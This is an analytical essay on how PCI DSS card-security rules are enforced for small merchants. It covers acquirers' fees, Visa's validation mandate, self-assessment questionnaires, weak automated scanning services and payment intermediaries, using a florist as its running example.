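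In September 2012 a judge let Cisero's describe in more detail the duties it thought U.S. Bank owed it. According to The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012), these included warning the restaurant that its till might not meet the standard and helping it get a fair hearing. The trade press does not seem to have reported how the case ended. Much of the story comes from the restaurant's own filings, because U.S. Bank and Elavon would not comment.

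If the filings are accurate, the acquirer did nothing about the restaurant's security until it had a bill to pass on. That bill could have ruined the owners, but the prospect of such a bill is a weak deterrent. Williams's 2014 study implies a breach rate for florists of about 1 in 9,600 a year. If every breached florist faced a demand as large as Elavon's $82,692, the expected cost would be about $9 a year per florist. A threshold of 10,000 accounts would also exempt many small shops from the charge for issuers' losses.

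### A yearly duty that Visa did not police

Visa's *New Small Merchant Data Security Requirements* (2015) looked like a way to make acquirers act earlier, because it made them responsible for their Level 4 merchants' yearly validation from January 2017. Visa limited the rule to the US and Canada because small merchants there had suffered the most breaches. Just before the mandate, Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) rated compliance lower among small merchants whose till software handles payments than among those with stand-alone terminals.

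Visa then told acquirers that it would "not proactively enforce or measure compliance with the new requirements" by individual merchants. It planned to add questions to the twice-yearly report, and it reserved the right to penalise an acquirer after a breach caused by a merchant's non-compliance. An acquirer with 50,000 merchants and 20,000 missing forms therefore ran much the same risk as before the mandate. It could be penalised if one of those merchants had a breach and an investigator blamed the merchant.

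Visa justified this light approach by saying that most acquirers already required small merchants to validate every year and that the new rule would put the others on an equal footing. Digital Transactions' *Acquirers, Small Merchants See More Risk-Reduction Value in PCI, Survey Shows* reports that 94% of acquirers already had a compliance programme for Level 4 merchants in 2011. Mobile Payments Today's *Acquirers struggling to raise merchant PCI compliance rates* gives a figure of roughly 95% for the 2018 edition of the same survey. Almost every acquirer had a programme before the mandate, yet most small merchants still had not validated, so the mandate extended an approach that was already failing.

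By September 2018 the duty also looked looser than in 2015. In the webinar *PCI DSS Validation*, Choong (2018), a Visa director, gave the minimum for Level 4 as a self-assessment questionnaire "or alternative validation as defined by acquirer". On that wording, the acquirer could decide what counted as proof.

Visa treated large merchants more strictly. Digital Transactions' *Visa Enhanced PCI Compliance Push Slated For Jan. 1 Start* describes Visa's plan for 2015 to penalise the acquirers of Level 1 and Level 2 merchants that had no plan for fixing their failures. Visa's rules allowed penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $200,000 for three or more. In the year to June 2015, validated compliance rose by five points to 93% at Level 2 but fell by two points to 95% at Level 1. At Level 3, which the plan did not cover, it rose by six points to 67%. These figures don't clearly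 show that penalties improved compliance.

### Compliance after the deadline

The best evidence on what followed comes from the yearly survey of acquirers that ControlScan ran with the Merchant Acquirers' Committee. Digital Transactions reported that fewer acquirers saw compliance rise than a year earlier. According to ControlScan, that round of the survey took place between 6 November and 10 December 2017, near the end of the mandate's first year. The result doesn't show how many merchants complied, but a new duty on millions of merchants ought to have made increases more common.

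Two years later, only 26% of respondents had a compliance rate above 60%, down from 42% in 2018, according to Digital Transactions' *Keeping Merchants PCI-Compliant Is Becoming Tougher, Survey Finds*. Half of those explaining the drop blamed merchants who had validated their compliance once and then let it lapse. Another 20% said they had been contacting merchants less often.

The Paypers' *Acquirers expect merchants to perform over 70 percent PCI compliance rate* (2019) covers a separate survey of 30 acquirers worldwide by Sysnet, a company that sells compliance services. The acquirers expected at least 70% of their Level 4 merchants to comply, but only 11% of the acquirers, or three or four companies, had achieved a rate above 70%.

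There are good reasons not to conclude that the mandate made compliance worse:

- Only 68 people answered the 2019 survey, and they need not have worked for the companies that answered in 2018. ControlScan drew its invitations from its own database and the Committee's.
- The figures count acquirers, so a reseller with 800 merchants weighs as much as a bank with 50,000.
- The same Visa programme let merchants with chip terminals stop validating, and it is not clear whether acquirers counted them as compliant. Forms could have become scarcer while shops became safer.

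Visa does not seem to have published any compliance figures from the acquirers' twice-yearly reports. A large improvement would probably have shown up anyway, but surveys did not show one.

### What acquirers charged small merchants

Acquirers put their own pressure on merchants by charging them fees. The first survey in the ControlScan series, in October 2011, drew replies from 146 banks, processors and resellers that sign up merchants on an acquirer's behalf. Digital Transactions reports that 88% charged small merchants a fee for taking part in a compliance programme, usually $50 to $100 a year. American Banker's *Fines May Not Persuade Merchants To Comply With PCI Standards* adds that 52% charged a separate fee to merchants that did not comply. Three-quarters of these acquirers set it at $11 to $25 a month, and 59% gave new merchants two or three months' grace.

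A non-compliant florist would therefore pay $132 to $300 a year in non-compliance fees, on top of the programme fee. The expected fine for a breach was about $2 a year, according to an estimate in Williams's study. The non-compliance fees total 66 to 150 times that amount and are charged monthly. If money alone could get small merchants to comply, these fees should have done so.

Among the acquirers that charged the fee, 80% believed that it worked. Heather Foster of ControlScan was less sure, saying that merchants who have not complied after two or three months of fees get used to paying them. Susan Matt, the Committee's chief financial officer, called fees "a short-term strategy". Their view fits what merchants told ControlScan in its other surveys. An owner who doesn't understand the standard can't comply to avoid the fee, and a small charge on a monthly statement is easy to ignore.

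The non-compliance fee also improves security less than it appears to. It normally stops once the acquirer has a satisfactory form, so a florist can end it by ticking "yes" to every question, even if some of the answers are false.

It is hard to say how common these fees are now. Digital Transactions reports that 23% of resellers charged them in the late 2019 survey, up from a historic range of 17% to 18%. These figures conflict with the 52% from 2011 unless the question or the mix of companies was different.

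### An enforcer that earns from non-compliance

An acquirer that charges for non-compliance loses income when a merchant complies. Suppose an acquirer has 50,000 small merchants, that 39% of them comply, as in Williams's study, and that the others pay $18 a month:

50,000 × 61% × $18 × 12 ≈ $6.6 million a year.

At the breach rate in the same study, about five of these merchants would have a known breach each year. At the average fine of $18,500 per breach, the networks would fine the acquirer about $96,000 a year, which its contracts might let it recover. The estimate of fee income is surely too high, because some merchants would still be in their grace period and others would refuse to pay. But even a tenth of that income would be nearly seven times the fines. One very bad breach could change the result for a single year.

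Foster told American Banker that fees probably do not cover the cost of breaches caused by non-compliance. She may be right if the cost includes everyone's losses. The acquirer pays only part of those, and on these figures it does better financially when its merchants ignore the standard. It therefore had little to gain from spending heavily to get the remaining 61% to comply, though the surveys contain no evidence that acquirers tried to keep merchants non-compliant.

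Matt also told Digital Transactions that a court might take a "non-compliance fee" to mean that the acquirer shared the blame when a non-compliant merchant had a breach. An acquirer that has charged a merchant the fee for 18 months has known for that long that the merchant was a risk. Matt expected acquirers to respond by charging the fee for a shorter period and then imposing a further penalty on merchants that still did not comply.

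The best defence of the fees is that helping small merchants costs money. Charles Denyer, who runs an accounting firm specialising in PCI DSS, points out in American Banker's *PCI Challenges Continue As ISOs Struggle With Small Merchants* that there are millions of these merchants and that contacting them is very costly. An annual programme fee of $50 to $100 from each of 50,000 merchants would raise $2.5 million to $5 million, which would pay for many calls to merchants who need help.

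In 2011 acquirers do not seem to have spent much of the money on educating small merchants. Digital Transactions reports that they did little beyond putting inserts in merchants' statements. Some have since done more. By late 2019, 44% of acquirers saw a benefit in combining regular communication with technology services such as a managed firewall, up from 35%, according to ControlScan. Others hire an outside company to run the programme, or reduce the programme fee for merchants that comply.

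Many acquirers say they want to give up the income from non-compliance fees. Help Net Security's *Small merchants are not effectively engaging with PCI programs* describes an earlier Sysnet survey in which 56% did not believe that fees drove compliance and 44% thought the fees damaged their brand. In the 2019 survey, 72% wanted to move away from the income, and almost 60% saw a managed compliance service as a workable alternative. Sysnet has a commercial interest in these findings, and acquirers that want to give up the income may not do so. ControlScan's survey from the same year found that the use of fees was rising. Among its respondents who explained a drop in compliance, one in ten blamed the reduction or removal of fees, so at least a few acquirers think the fees had helped.

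### Whether small merchants would leave

Acquirers also hold back because they fear losing customers if they insist on compliance. Among the companies that did not charge non-compliance fees in late 2019, 77% gave strategic and competitive reasons and 23% said that fees do not raise compliance, according to Digital Transactions. Darrell Story, who ran a merchant services firm in Texas, told American Banker that some resellers call PCI DSS "a big hoax" and tell merchants that a rival's monthly fee is a rip-off.

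The best data on how often small merchants change payment provider come from Britain. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned a survey of 1,037 merchants with card sales of up to £10 million a year for its *Market review into card-acquiring services* (2021). Only 16% had changed provider in the previous two years, which could mean as few as 8% a year. Another 43% said they never looked at other providers. Of these, 54% said they were satisfied with their current one and 29% said they had no time to look. Visa's research found a similar rate, 17% in two years.

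The regulator found several obstacles to switching acquirers. Acquirers don't usually publish their prices, and their contracts have no end date that would prompt a merchant to shop around. A card terminal typically won't work with a new acquirer, and its contract may run for three to five years, with a large fee for leaving early. A small merchant is therefore unlikely to switch just to avoid compliance reminders.

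So acquirers could probably press small merchants harder without losing many of them. But the survey isn't conclusive, because it covered British merchants under the pressure their acquirers were already applying, and more pressure might lead more of them to consider switching. Among those who had switched, 16% gave a price increase as a reason, and to a merchant a non-compliance fee is a price increase. Low switching also makes each customer more valuable. If 8% leave every year, the average merchant stays for about twelve years, so an acquirer that drives one away by insisting on a form may lose a decade of income.

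Denyer proposed refusing a merchant account to anyone who had not completed training, just as a state refuses a driving licence to someone who fails the eye test. He thought this would bring compliance to 100%. That is too optimistic, because merchants also lapse after opening an account, but the condition would apply when a merchant most wants something from the acquirer. No acquirer would want to be the only one to impose it. Visa could have removed that problem by checking that every acquirer imposed the same condition. It said in 2015 that it wanted "a level playing field", but it left acquirers free to compete by asking less of merchants.

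### Whether higher compliance meant fewer breaches

One result of the 2011 survey seems to justify the effort. Every acquirer with 10% or less of its small merchants in compliance had at least one merchant with a breach in the previous year, compared with only 17% of acquirers with 61% or more in compliance. American Banker gives the figures for two of the groups in between.

ControlScan's commercial interest in the result is a reason for caution. The measure is a bigger problem. The respondents included resellers with fewer than 1,000 merchants and others with more than 50,000, and an acquirer with more merchants is more likely to have *at least one* with a breach. If each merchant has a 1 in 9,600 chance of a known breach in a year, as in Williams's study, an acquirer with *N* merchants has at least one breach with probability

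1 − (1 − 1/9,600)^*N*.

That is about 10% for 1,000 merchants and over 99% for 50,000, without any difference in how careful the merchants are.

The table compares the survey results with what two opposite assumptions predict. One is that only the number of merchants matters, not their compliance. The other is that all acquirers are the same size and compliant merchants never have a breach. The last column uses the midpoint of each compliance band (80% for the top one) and a number of merchants chosen to match the 50% result.

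| Small merchants in compliance | Acquirers with at least one breach | Merchants per acquirer that would give this result if compliance had no effect | Expected result if acquirers were equal in size and compliance prevented every breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 100% | over 44,000 | 55% |
| 11% to 25% | 50% | about 6,700 | 50% |
| 41% to 60% | 36% | about 4,300 | 34% |
| 61% or more | 17% | about 1,800 | 16% |

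Both assumptions fit three of the four rows almost perfectly. The sizes in the third column are all within the range of the companies that answered, and it is plausible that a reseller with 1,800 merchants can telephone each of them while a bank with 44,000 can't. The figures in the last column are also close to the survey's, except in the first row. A rise in compliance from about 5% to about 18% cannot by itself halve the chance of a breach, so the 100% must have some other cause. The acquirers in that group may have been very large or few in number.

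Equipment could produce the same pattern. Going by Visa's 2015 description, an acquirer whose customers are mostly florists with stand-alone terminals would have more compliant merchants. It would also have fewer breaches, because thieves targeted till software. Its merchants would be safer because of their equipment, even if none of them had read the standard. A fair test would compare breaches per thousand merchants among acquirers of similar size whose merchants use similar equipment, and nobody seems to have published one.

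## Self-assessment questionnaires and automated scans

An acquirer that presses a florist to comply with PCI DSS usually gets back a self-assessment questionnaire, sometimes with a report from an automated scan of the florist's website. Few people ever check the florist's answers. The scan is an independent check, but it covers only a small part of PCI DSS. In a 2019 experiment, all six scanning services tested passed a shop with serious security faults.

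### How a merchant picks a form

The PCI Security Standards Council publishes nine questionnaires for merchants. Its *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025) sorts merchants by how they take payments, since a shop that never handles card numbers itself has less to protect. The table covers all but the newest questionnaire, which is for merchants who take cards on a phone or tablet with an approved reader.

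| Form | Who can use it | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SAQ P2PE | Merchants whose terminals all belong to an encryption product on the Council's list | 21 |
| SAQ A | Online, postal and telephone sellers that leave all handling of card data to compliant outside companies | 27 |
| SAQ B | Merchants with stand-alone terminals that dial out over a phone line | 27 |
| SAQ B-IP | Merchants with approved stand-alone terminals that use an internet connection | 49 |
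| SAQ C-VT | Merchants who type card numbers into a processor's web page on an isolated computer | 54 |
| SAQ C | Single shops whose till software is online but isolated from their other systems | 132 |
| SAQ A-EP | Online sellers whose own website affects the security of the payment page | 139 |
| SAQ D | Everyone else, including any merchant that stores card data electronically | 252 |

The counts for SAQ A and SAQ A-EP are the Council's. The others are for version 4.0 of the standard and come from Dionach, a security company. They may be slightly off, because Dionach counted 151 requirements in SAQ A-EP and the Council counts 139. Dionach's count for SAQ D fell from 330 under the previous version to 252, but that doesn't mean less work, because the Council kept many of the old items as bullet points under a single tick box.

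A florist with one internet-connected terminal on the counter probably needs SAQ B-IP. To use that form, the florist has to know that the terminal is on the Council's list of approved devices, reaches the processor without relying on a computer or phone, and is adequately separated from the shop's other equipment. If the terminal connects to the till, the florist needs a longer form, probably SAQ D if the till also shares a network with the office computer.

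Merchants confirm their own eligibility for a self-assessment questionnaire, although the PCI Security Standards Council encourages them to check first with whoever will receive it, according to the Council's *SAQs for PCI DSS v4.0.1 Bulletin* (2024). Choosing the wrong questionnaire can do more damage than answering a question wrongly, because the merchant never sees the rules that the questionnaire leaves out.

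### The same shop with two checkouts

If the florist starts selling bouquets online, the simplest arrangement is a "pay" button that sends the customer to a page run by a payment processor, or a frame inside the florist's page that shows the processor's payment form. The florist can then use SAQ A, which has 27 requirements.

If the florist wants a checkout that matches the rest of the site, a web designer might build the card form on the florist's own pages. The customer's browser still sends the card number straight to the processor, bypassing the florist's server, but the florist now has to use SAQ A-EP, which has 139 requirements. If the number does pass through the florist's server, the florist has to use SAQ D. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), the signature section starts on page 107. A customer might not notice the difference between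 the three checkouts.

Many shops do not have to meet all 27 requirements. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A and Attestation of Compliance* (2025), 13 of them concern the web server that holds the payment link or frame, such as changing default passwords and installing critical security updates within a month. Another eight concern paper records with card numbers on them, and the last six concern suppliers and a plan for security incidents. A florist who keeps no such paper records has 19 requirements to meet, or six if another company also runs the whole website.

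The jump from 27 to 139 is larger than the difference in risk. A thief who breaks into the florist's website can alter a card form there to copy numbers as customers type them, but could also change the link to the processor so that it leads to a fake payment page. The Council added scans to SAQ A because of breaches at merchants that use the form.

### What the florist signs and who reads it

For each requirement on SAQ A, the Council describes how the merchant should test itself, whether by examining documents and settings, watching someone do the task, or interviewing staff. A florist with one assistant would interview the assistant. The florist then marks the requirement as in place, in place through a substitute measure, not applicable, or not in place. The florist must also fill in a worksheet for any substitute measure and give a reason for any "not applicable". A single "not in place"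 makes the whole form non-compliant, unless a law prevents the merchant from meeting the requirement.

An executive officer of the business, which for most florists means the owner, signs the form. The owner confirms that the answers fairly represent the results of the assessment and that the business will maintain its security measures "at all times". The owner sends the form to the acquirer with any scan reports, but does not have to attach evidence for the other answers unless the acquirer asks for it.

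Acquirers probably don't ask often. Rahaman and colleagues argue that nobody can efficiently read millions of these reports by hand, and suspect that nobody does it well. A member of the Council told them that card networks and acquirers needed an automatic way to inspect the reports.

A florist who lies on the form also risks little when submitting it. Rahaman and colleagues noted that Nevada, Minnesota and Washington refer to PCI DSS in their laws, but they found no penalty there for an untruthful answer. They are computer scientists, and a lawyer might find other grounds for action, such as breach of the florist's contract with the acquirer. In practice the main danger comes after a theft, when an investigator compares the answers with the shop's actual practices.

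A scan can replace only a little of this trust. Rahaman and colleagues sorted the 340 questions in the SAQ D then in use and found that an outside scanner could check 31 of them, or about 9%. Another 271 concerned company policies or the workings of the merchant's applications, which no outside scanner could check.

### Six scanning services and a shop full of faults

A scanning vendor tests a website from outside by sending it requests and studying the replies. Merchants on SAQ A with a website that links to or contains a payment page need a passing scan at least every three months. They have to fix serious faults, generally those scoring at least 4 on a standard ten-point scale, and have the site scanned again.

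Rahaman and colleagues tested these scans on an online shop they built from software that real merchants use. They planted 35 faults in it. Six concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and a scanner cannot detect those from outside. A merchant had to fix 26 of the other 29 before the shop could pass.

The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with every fault in place. The researchers then repaired only the faults that service required them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the service certified the shop. The last column of the table therefore shows how many detectable faults a merchant could leave unrepaired and still get a certificate.

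| Price a year | On the approved list | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 (two services, one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

A florist could not have judged the scanning services by price. The $495 service used the same scanning system as the $2,995 service and got the same results, and a shop that passed the $250 scan had fewer faults left than a shop that passed either of the other two. Even the best service certified a shop with seven faults, all on the must-fix list.

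All six services missed that the shop's login and registration pages worked over an unencrypted connection. They also missed two login pages where a thief could type database commands into the form, a well-known way to steal customer records. Five services found none of the eight faults in the shop's own web software, and the sixth found two.

Some of these failures are forgivable. The monitored services each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, including attempts to find this kind of hole. The researchers tried four general-purpose web scanners on the faults that the approved services had missed. One found the unencrypted connection, another found one of the two vulnerable login pages, and the two commercial scanners found none of them.

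Certifying the shop after finding a fault is harder to excuse. All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only two made the researchers close it. Five of the six broke the guidelines by certifying the shop despite finding at least one fault that should have failed it.

The merchant chooses and pays the scanning service, and wants to pass the scan. A strict service may lose customers to a lenient one, just as an acquirer may if it insists on compliance. Rahaman and colleagues were hopeful that this could be fixed, because the Council decides which vendors stay on the approved list. The Council told them that it routinely warns or removes vendors after customer feedback, and keeps changing its approval tests so that vendors can't learn to pass them. But a florist who has just received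 a certificate has no reason to complain, and would not know what the scan had missed.

Six services and one artificial shop are a small sample, and two of the services were not on the approved list. The experiment still shows that a passing scan in 2019 could be very weak evidence that a shop was secure.

### Faults in 1,203 real shops

The researchers also used their own tool to test 1,203 live websites that took card payments. It checked for 17 of the 29 faults without disturbing the sites. In May 2019, 94% of the sites had at least one fault and 86% had at least one that should have disqualified them. About 43% had two or more disqualifying faults.

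One fault accounts for much of the 86%. On 760 of the sites, or 63%, the main page loaded scripts from other companies without checking that nobody had altered them. Scripts are small programs that run in the customer's browser, and a tampered one can steal card numbers. But the tool looked for this fault on a site's main page, and customers often pay on a different page. The published totals imply that between 43% and 66% of the sites had a disqualifying fault other than this one. The lower figure counts the 520 sites that had two or more disqualifying faults, since at least one of those must be a different fault. The upper figure adds the 271 sites whose disqualifying faults did not include the script fault, and assumes that none of them are among the 520.

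The sites came from Alexa, a ranking of websites by traffic, and included those of large companies. The less popular sites did worse. Of 105 sites near the bottom of Alexa's top million, 95% had a disqualifying fault, against 82% of 288 sites near the top. Twenty-seven of the 105 had left a database port open to the internet, and none of the 288 had. A typical florist's website probably gets less traffic than any of these, so its security may well be worse, although a florist who rents a ready-made online shop from a large platform could do much better.

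Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the 1,203 sites had passed a scan at some point, because acquirers require it. That is doubtful for small merchants, since acquirers in the 2014 survey counted only 39% of them as compliant. Some of the faulty sites may never have had a scan, and for those the acquirers were more at fault than the scanning services. The results are also more than seven years old. The Council has since rewritten the standard, and scanning services may have improved, so the 86% is a poor guide to how many shops would fail today.

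### A simpler form for small merchants

The PCI Security Standards Council tried to make self-assessment easier in August 2018 with *Data Security Essentials for Small Merchants*, a set of guides and short evaluation forms for common payment systems. One form, for restaurants that bring a wireless terminal to the table, has plain statements about passwords, paper receipts and terminals, each with an explanation of why the practice matters. One piece of advice is to photograph the terminals when they are new, so that staff will notice if a criminal attaches a device to one.

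The simpler form's biggest improvement is that a merchant can answer "I do this sometimes" or "I do not know / I do not understand", which SAQ A does not allow. In ControlScan's 2011 survey, most of the merchants who knew about the standard but had not validated said that they didn't understand it. Such an owner has to guess, give up or admit to non-compliance on the ordinary form, but can report not understanding on the simpler one, so the acquirer knows which merchants to call.

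The form is still not simple. Before reaching the statements, the restaurant owner has to confirm eight facts about the payment system, including whether the terminal sends data to separate "payment middleware" and whether it belongs to a listed encryption product. The owner also needs the acquirer's agreement to use the form, because the acquirer decides whether to accept it as proof. A month later, Visa's minimum for Level 4 merchants allowed acquirers this discretion, since it required either a questionnaire or an alternative that the acquirer defines.

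An acquirer had little reason to offer the evaluation. An owner who answered "I do not know" would create more work for the acquirer than one who ticked "in place", and the acquirer would have to report the unsure owner as non-compliant. The Council may since have dropped the evaluation. Its January 2025 version of SAQ A lists the guides from the same set among its resources for smaller merchants, but not the evaluation forms.

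### What the Council removed from SAQ A in 2025

The Council made SAQ A stricter in version 4.0, then reversed part of the change. Two of the new requirements dealt with scripts on payment pages. Requirement 6.4.3 obliged merchants to control those scripts, and requirement 11.6.1 obliged them to have a way of detecting tampering with the pages. Both would have become compulsory after 31 March 2025. The Council later added requirement 12.3.1, a written risk analysis to support the tamper detection.

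In January 2025, two months before that date, the Council removed all three from SAQ A. Malone (2025), in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, attributed the decision to feedback that the two script requirements were complex to implement. All three requirements remain in PCI DSS itself.

In exchange, online merchants now qualify for SAQ A only if they declare that their site is safe from script attacks that might harm their online sales systems. The count for a shop with a framed payment form fell only from 29 in the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is New for the PCI DSS v4.0 SAQs* (2023) to 27, because the Council had not yet added the risk analysis in 2023.

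This change shortened the form but arguably made it harder to answer honestly. The old requirements were specific jobs that a florist could give to a web designer, while the new statement is a promise about the result that security specialists would hesitate to make about their own websites. A florist who isn't sure has to find out or move to a longer form, perhaps SAQ A-EP with its 139 requirements, whereas ticking the box takes a second.

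The PCI Security Standards Council soon had to explain how a merchant could confirm the statement, in its *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants*. Akamai's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* interprets the statement as covering the entire website, not just the payment pages. Akamai sells protection against script attacks and benefits from a broad reading, but the wording does refer to the merchant's "site". The payment processor Adyen offers merchants security information and scans of their payment integration to help them qualify, according to its *SAQ A eligibility*. Most florists will probably have to rely on such help.

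The quarterly scan stayed on the questionnaire. It is a weak replacement for the script requirements if scanners still perform as they did in 2019, when only one of the six services tested detected the missing check on outside scripts.

### Signatures or security

An obvious objection to self-assessment is that owners can sign the form without meeting its requirements, because a false "in place" satisfies the acquirer as well as a true one. Owners must also complete the form every year, and many stop after the first time.

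The best argument for the self-assessment questionnaire is that it makes the owner find out where the card data is. On SAQ A, a florist describes how the business handles card data and lists every outside company that could affect its security. The florist also has to write down what to do after a security breach. For a small shop, the PCI Security Standards Council accepts a page in the back office with the numbers to call. An owner who does all this honestly learns things that most small merchants don't seem to know.

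But an honest owner can still be wrong. The till at Cisero's stored card numbers without any obvious sign, and an owner with such a till could sincerely declare that the shop stored no card data. The supplier might have corrected the mistake if asked, provided it knew and was willing to say. Otherwise the signed questionnaire records only what the owner believes, and the scan can't correct it because it can't detect stored data from outside.

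A recruitment agency assessing its own use of AI would be in a similar position. It could list its tools and suppliers and describe who reads the shortlist, but it could not tell from the screen whether the software marks applicants down for a career gap. A questionnaire for deployers would probably work best if it covered only what the firm does itself and left questions about the model to the provider.

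Visa's figures on breached small merchants don't show whether the objection or the reply is right, because careful owners may be more likely to return the questionnaire. Settling the matter would require comparing similar shops, only some of which had to complete the questionnaire.

Choosing a questionnaire may do more good than answering it. According to GRC Solutions' *PCI DSS Which PCI SAQ Is Right for My Business*, nearly all online merchants aim for SAQ A. A florist who learns that a custom checkout means 139 requirements instead of 27 has a strong reason to let a processor run the payment page. The shop's own systems then hold no card numbers for a thief to find, even if the owner fills in the form carelessly.

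## What intermediaries achieved by taking the duty over

A florist who lets a payment processor run the online checkout hands much of the work of PCI DSS to an intermediary, a company between the rule-maker and the small firm. Terminal suppliers, till installers and software companies can also take over parts of it. Intermediaries probably helped small merchants most by changing the equipment so that card numbers never entered the shop's systems. But they were also the main way in for thieves. Visa linked 80% of small-merchant breaches to companies that installed or maintained tills badly, and few of those companies ever joined the certification scheme that Visa told merchants to rely on.

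### Help with the form, help with the work, or less to protect

An acquirer or a specialist company can help the florist fill in the self-assessment questionnaire, for instance over the phone. This raises the number of returned forms, but the shop is no safer unless the florist also changes something. A supplier can instead do the security work itself, such as running the shop's firewall and updating the till software, which makes the shop safer for as long as the supplier does the job well. Or a supplier can change how the shop takes cards so that there is little left to steal, and an owner's forgetfulness matters much less.

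Acquirers have not clearly favoured one way of helping merchants comply. Financial IT's *New Survey Reveals SME PCI Compliance and Security Crisis* (2018) covers a survey by the compliance company Sysnet, in which 76% of acquirers favoured regular calls and emails to merchants, 72% favoured merchant education and 72% favoured a managed service that does the work. Sysnet's chief executive, Gabriel Moynagh, argued that small businesses lack "the knowledge, time or resources" to comply, whatever the acquirer charges them. Sysnet's product completes the form and installs security tools, at a price that Moynagh put at or below the usual non-compliance fees. Elavon, the processor in the Cisero's dispute, worked with Sysnet to offer its merchants such a service and said it was seeing positive results, but gave no figures. Nobody seems to have compared breaches at merchants with and without a managed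 service.

### Taking cards without holding card numbers

When a customer orders a bouquet from the florist's website through a hosted payment page, pressing "pay" sends the customer's browser to a page on the processor's server, along with the order number and the amount. The customer types the card number there, so the florist's server never receives it. The processor gets the issuer's approval, returns the customer to the florist's site and tells the florist that the order is paid. A framed payment form works in much the same way, except that the processor's page appears in a window inside the florist's page. The browser prevents the rest of the florist's page from reading what the customer types there.

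Point-to-point encryption does a similar job at the counter. When a customer taps a card, the terminal encrypts the number with a secret key that the florist cannot read. The number stays encrypted as it travels through the till, the shop's network and the internet to the encryption supplier, which decrypts it. *Minimizing Payment Risks for Merchants Using Integrators/Resellers* (Lambertson and Lee, 2015), a Visa webinar, describes malware that copies card data from a till's memory during a sale. On a till with point-to-point encryption, that malware collects only numbers that the thief can't read.

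Some shops need the card number again later. If the florist sells a weekly bouquet by subscription, the processor can keep the number and give the florist a substitute called a token. Each week the florist sends the token, and the processor looks up the card and charges it. A thief who steals the florist's list of tokens can't shop with them, because a token presented as a card number will be "identified as stolen and rejected", according to Lambertson and Lee. Tokenisation doesn't protect the number when the customer first enters it, so the florist still needs a hosted page or an encrypting terminal.

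| Method | What a thief finds in the shop's systems | What a thief can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted payment page | Order numbers and amounts | Redirecting the customer to a fake payment page, or covering the processor's form with a fake one |
| Point-to-point encryption | Encrypted card numbers | Tampering with the terminal or swapping it for another |
| Tokenisation | Tokens | Stealing the number when the customer first enters it, or stealing the florist's login to the processor |

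### The duties that stay with the florist

These methods shrink the florist's duties but do not end them. A shop whose internet-connected till is not isolated from its other systems has to use SAQ D, with 252 requirements by Dionach's count. If the shop moves all its card payments to a listed encryption product, it can use the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire P2PE and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), which has 21. Six of those apply only to shops that keep card details on paper or ask for the security code on the card. The other 15 apply to nearly everyone:

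- Five concern the terminals. The florist has to list them by serial number, inspect them for tampering, and train staff to check the identity of anyone who turns up to repair one.
- Four concern a security policy and staff awareness, for which a short document and a flyer in the back office can be enough.
- Five concern suppliers. The florist has to list them, get each to accept responsibility in writing for the card data it handles, and check at least once a year that each still complies.
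- One is a plan for security incidents.

The florist can do most of the work on terminals and staff in an afternoon. The supplier duties are odder, because the florist has to supervise a payment company, though in practice the yearly check probably means asking for a certificate. The Council says that using a compliant supplier does not make the merchant compliant. If a supplier fails to meet a requirement it took on for the florist, the florist has to report that requirement as "not in place". An encryption product can also drop off the Council's list of validated products when its approval expires, and the florist then has to ask the acquirer whether the short form is still acceptable.

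A recruitment agency would have the same difficulty with the provider of its screening software. It could ask each year for written confirmation that the provider had tested the model for bias, but could not judge whether the tests were any good.

Some online shops must also state that their site is safe from script attacks. The PCI Security Standards Council says this duty applies only to shops that embed the processor's form in their own page, not to those that send customers to the processor's site. A florist who finds the statement daunting can therefore avoid it by redirecting customers, though the risk of a fake payment page remains.

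According to the PCI Security Standards Council, a florist who keeps the embedded form can satisfy the condition by protecting the page, personally or through another company, or by getting confirmation from the payment processor. Confirmation seems much better for a small shop, because the processor employs people who understand script attacks, and one properly researched answer can serve all its merchants.

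### Visa's reward for safer equipment

Visa's Technology Innovation Program gave acquirers and merchants a reason to change equipment. It excuses a merchant from yearly validation if at least 75% of its transactions come through chip terminals or validated encryption, and if it keeps no sensitive authentication data, meaning the full contents of the magnetic stripe, the card's security code or the PIN. Visa opened the programme to Level 4 merchants in October 2015, in the same bulletin that required other Level 4 merchants to validate every year. Williams, the consultant behind the 2014 study, said in Digital Transactions' *New Visa Security Requirements Aim To Reduce Small Merchants' Data Breaches* (2015) that the new requirement might nudge merchants towards products that qualify for the exemption.

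Visa has since widened the exemption. One version of Visa's *Minimum merchant qualification standards* counts only chip terminals and encryption, and requires mainly online merchants to validate every year. Another version also counts tokenised payments, and lets online sellers with 25% to 74% of their transactions tokenised validate every two years. A merchant that has had a breach can't use the exemption until it has validated its compliance.

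Acquirers can check the 75% test themselves, because they process the payments and can count how many came through a chip terminal, whereas a questionnaire relies on the merchant's word. Small merchants did not have to apply. Digital Transactions' *Visa Tweaks a Deadline, but Proceeds With PCI Compliance Plan* (2016) quotes Eduardo Perez, a senior Visa executive, saying that the company would look "across the acquirer's portfolio" rather than at individual merchants.

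The condition about stored data is harder to check because an acquirer can't see what is on a till's hard drive. The owner of a till like the one at Cisero's would not know either.

The exemption also treats chip terminals and encryption as equivalent, although they protect different things. A chip produces a one-time code for each sale, which stops a thief from using stolen data to make a counterfeit card, but it doesn't hide the card number. A chip terminal without encryption may pass a readable number to the till, and a thief who copies it can try it at online shops that don't ask for the security code. Up to a quarter of sales may also bypass the safer channels, which is up to 2,500 a year for a florist with 10,000 annual card sales.

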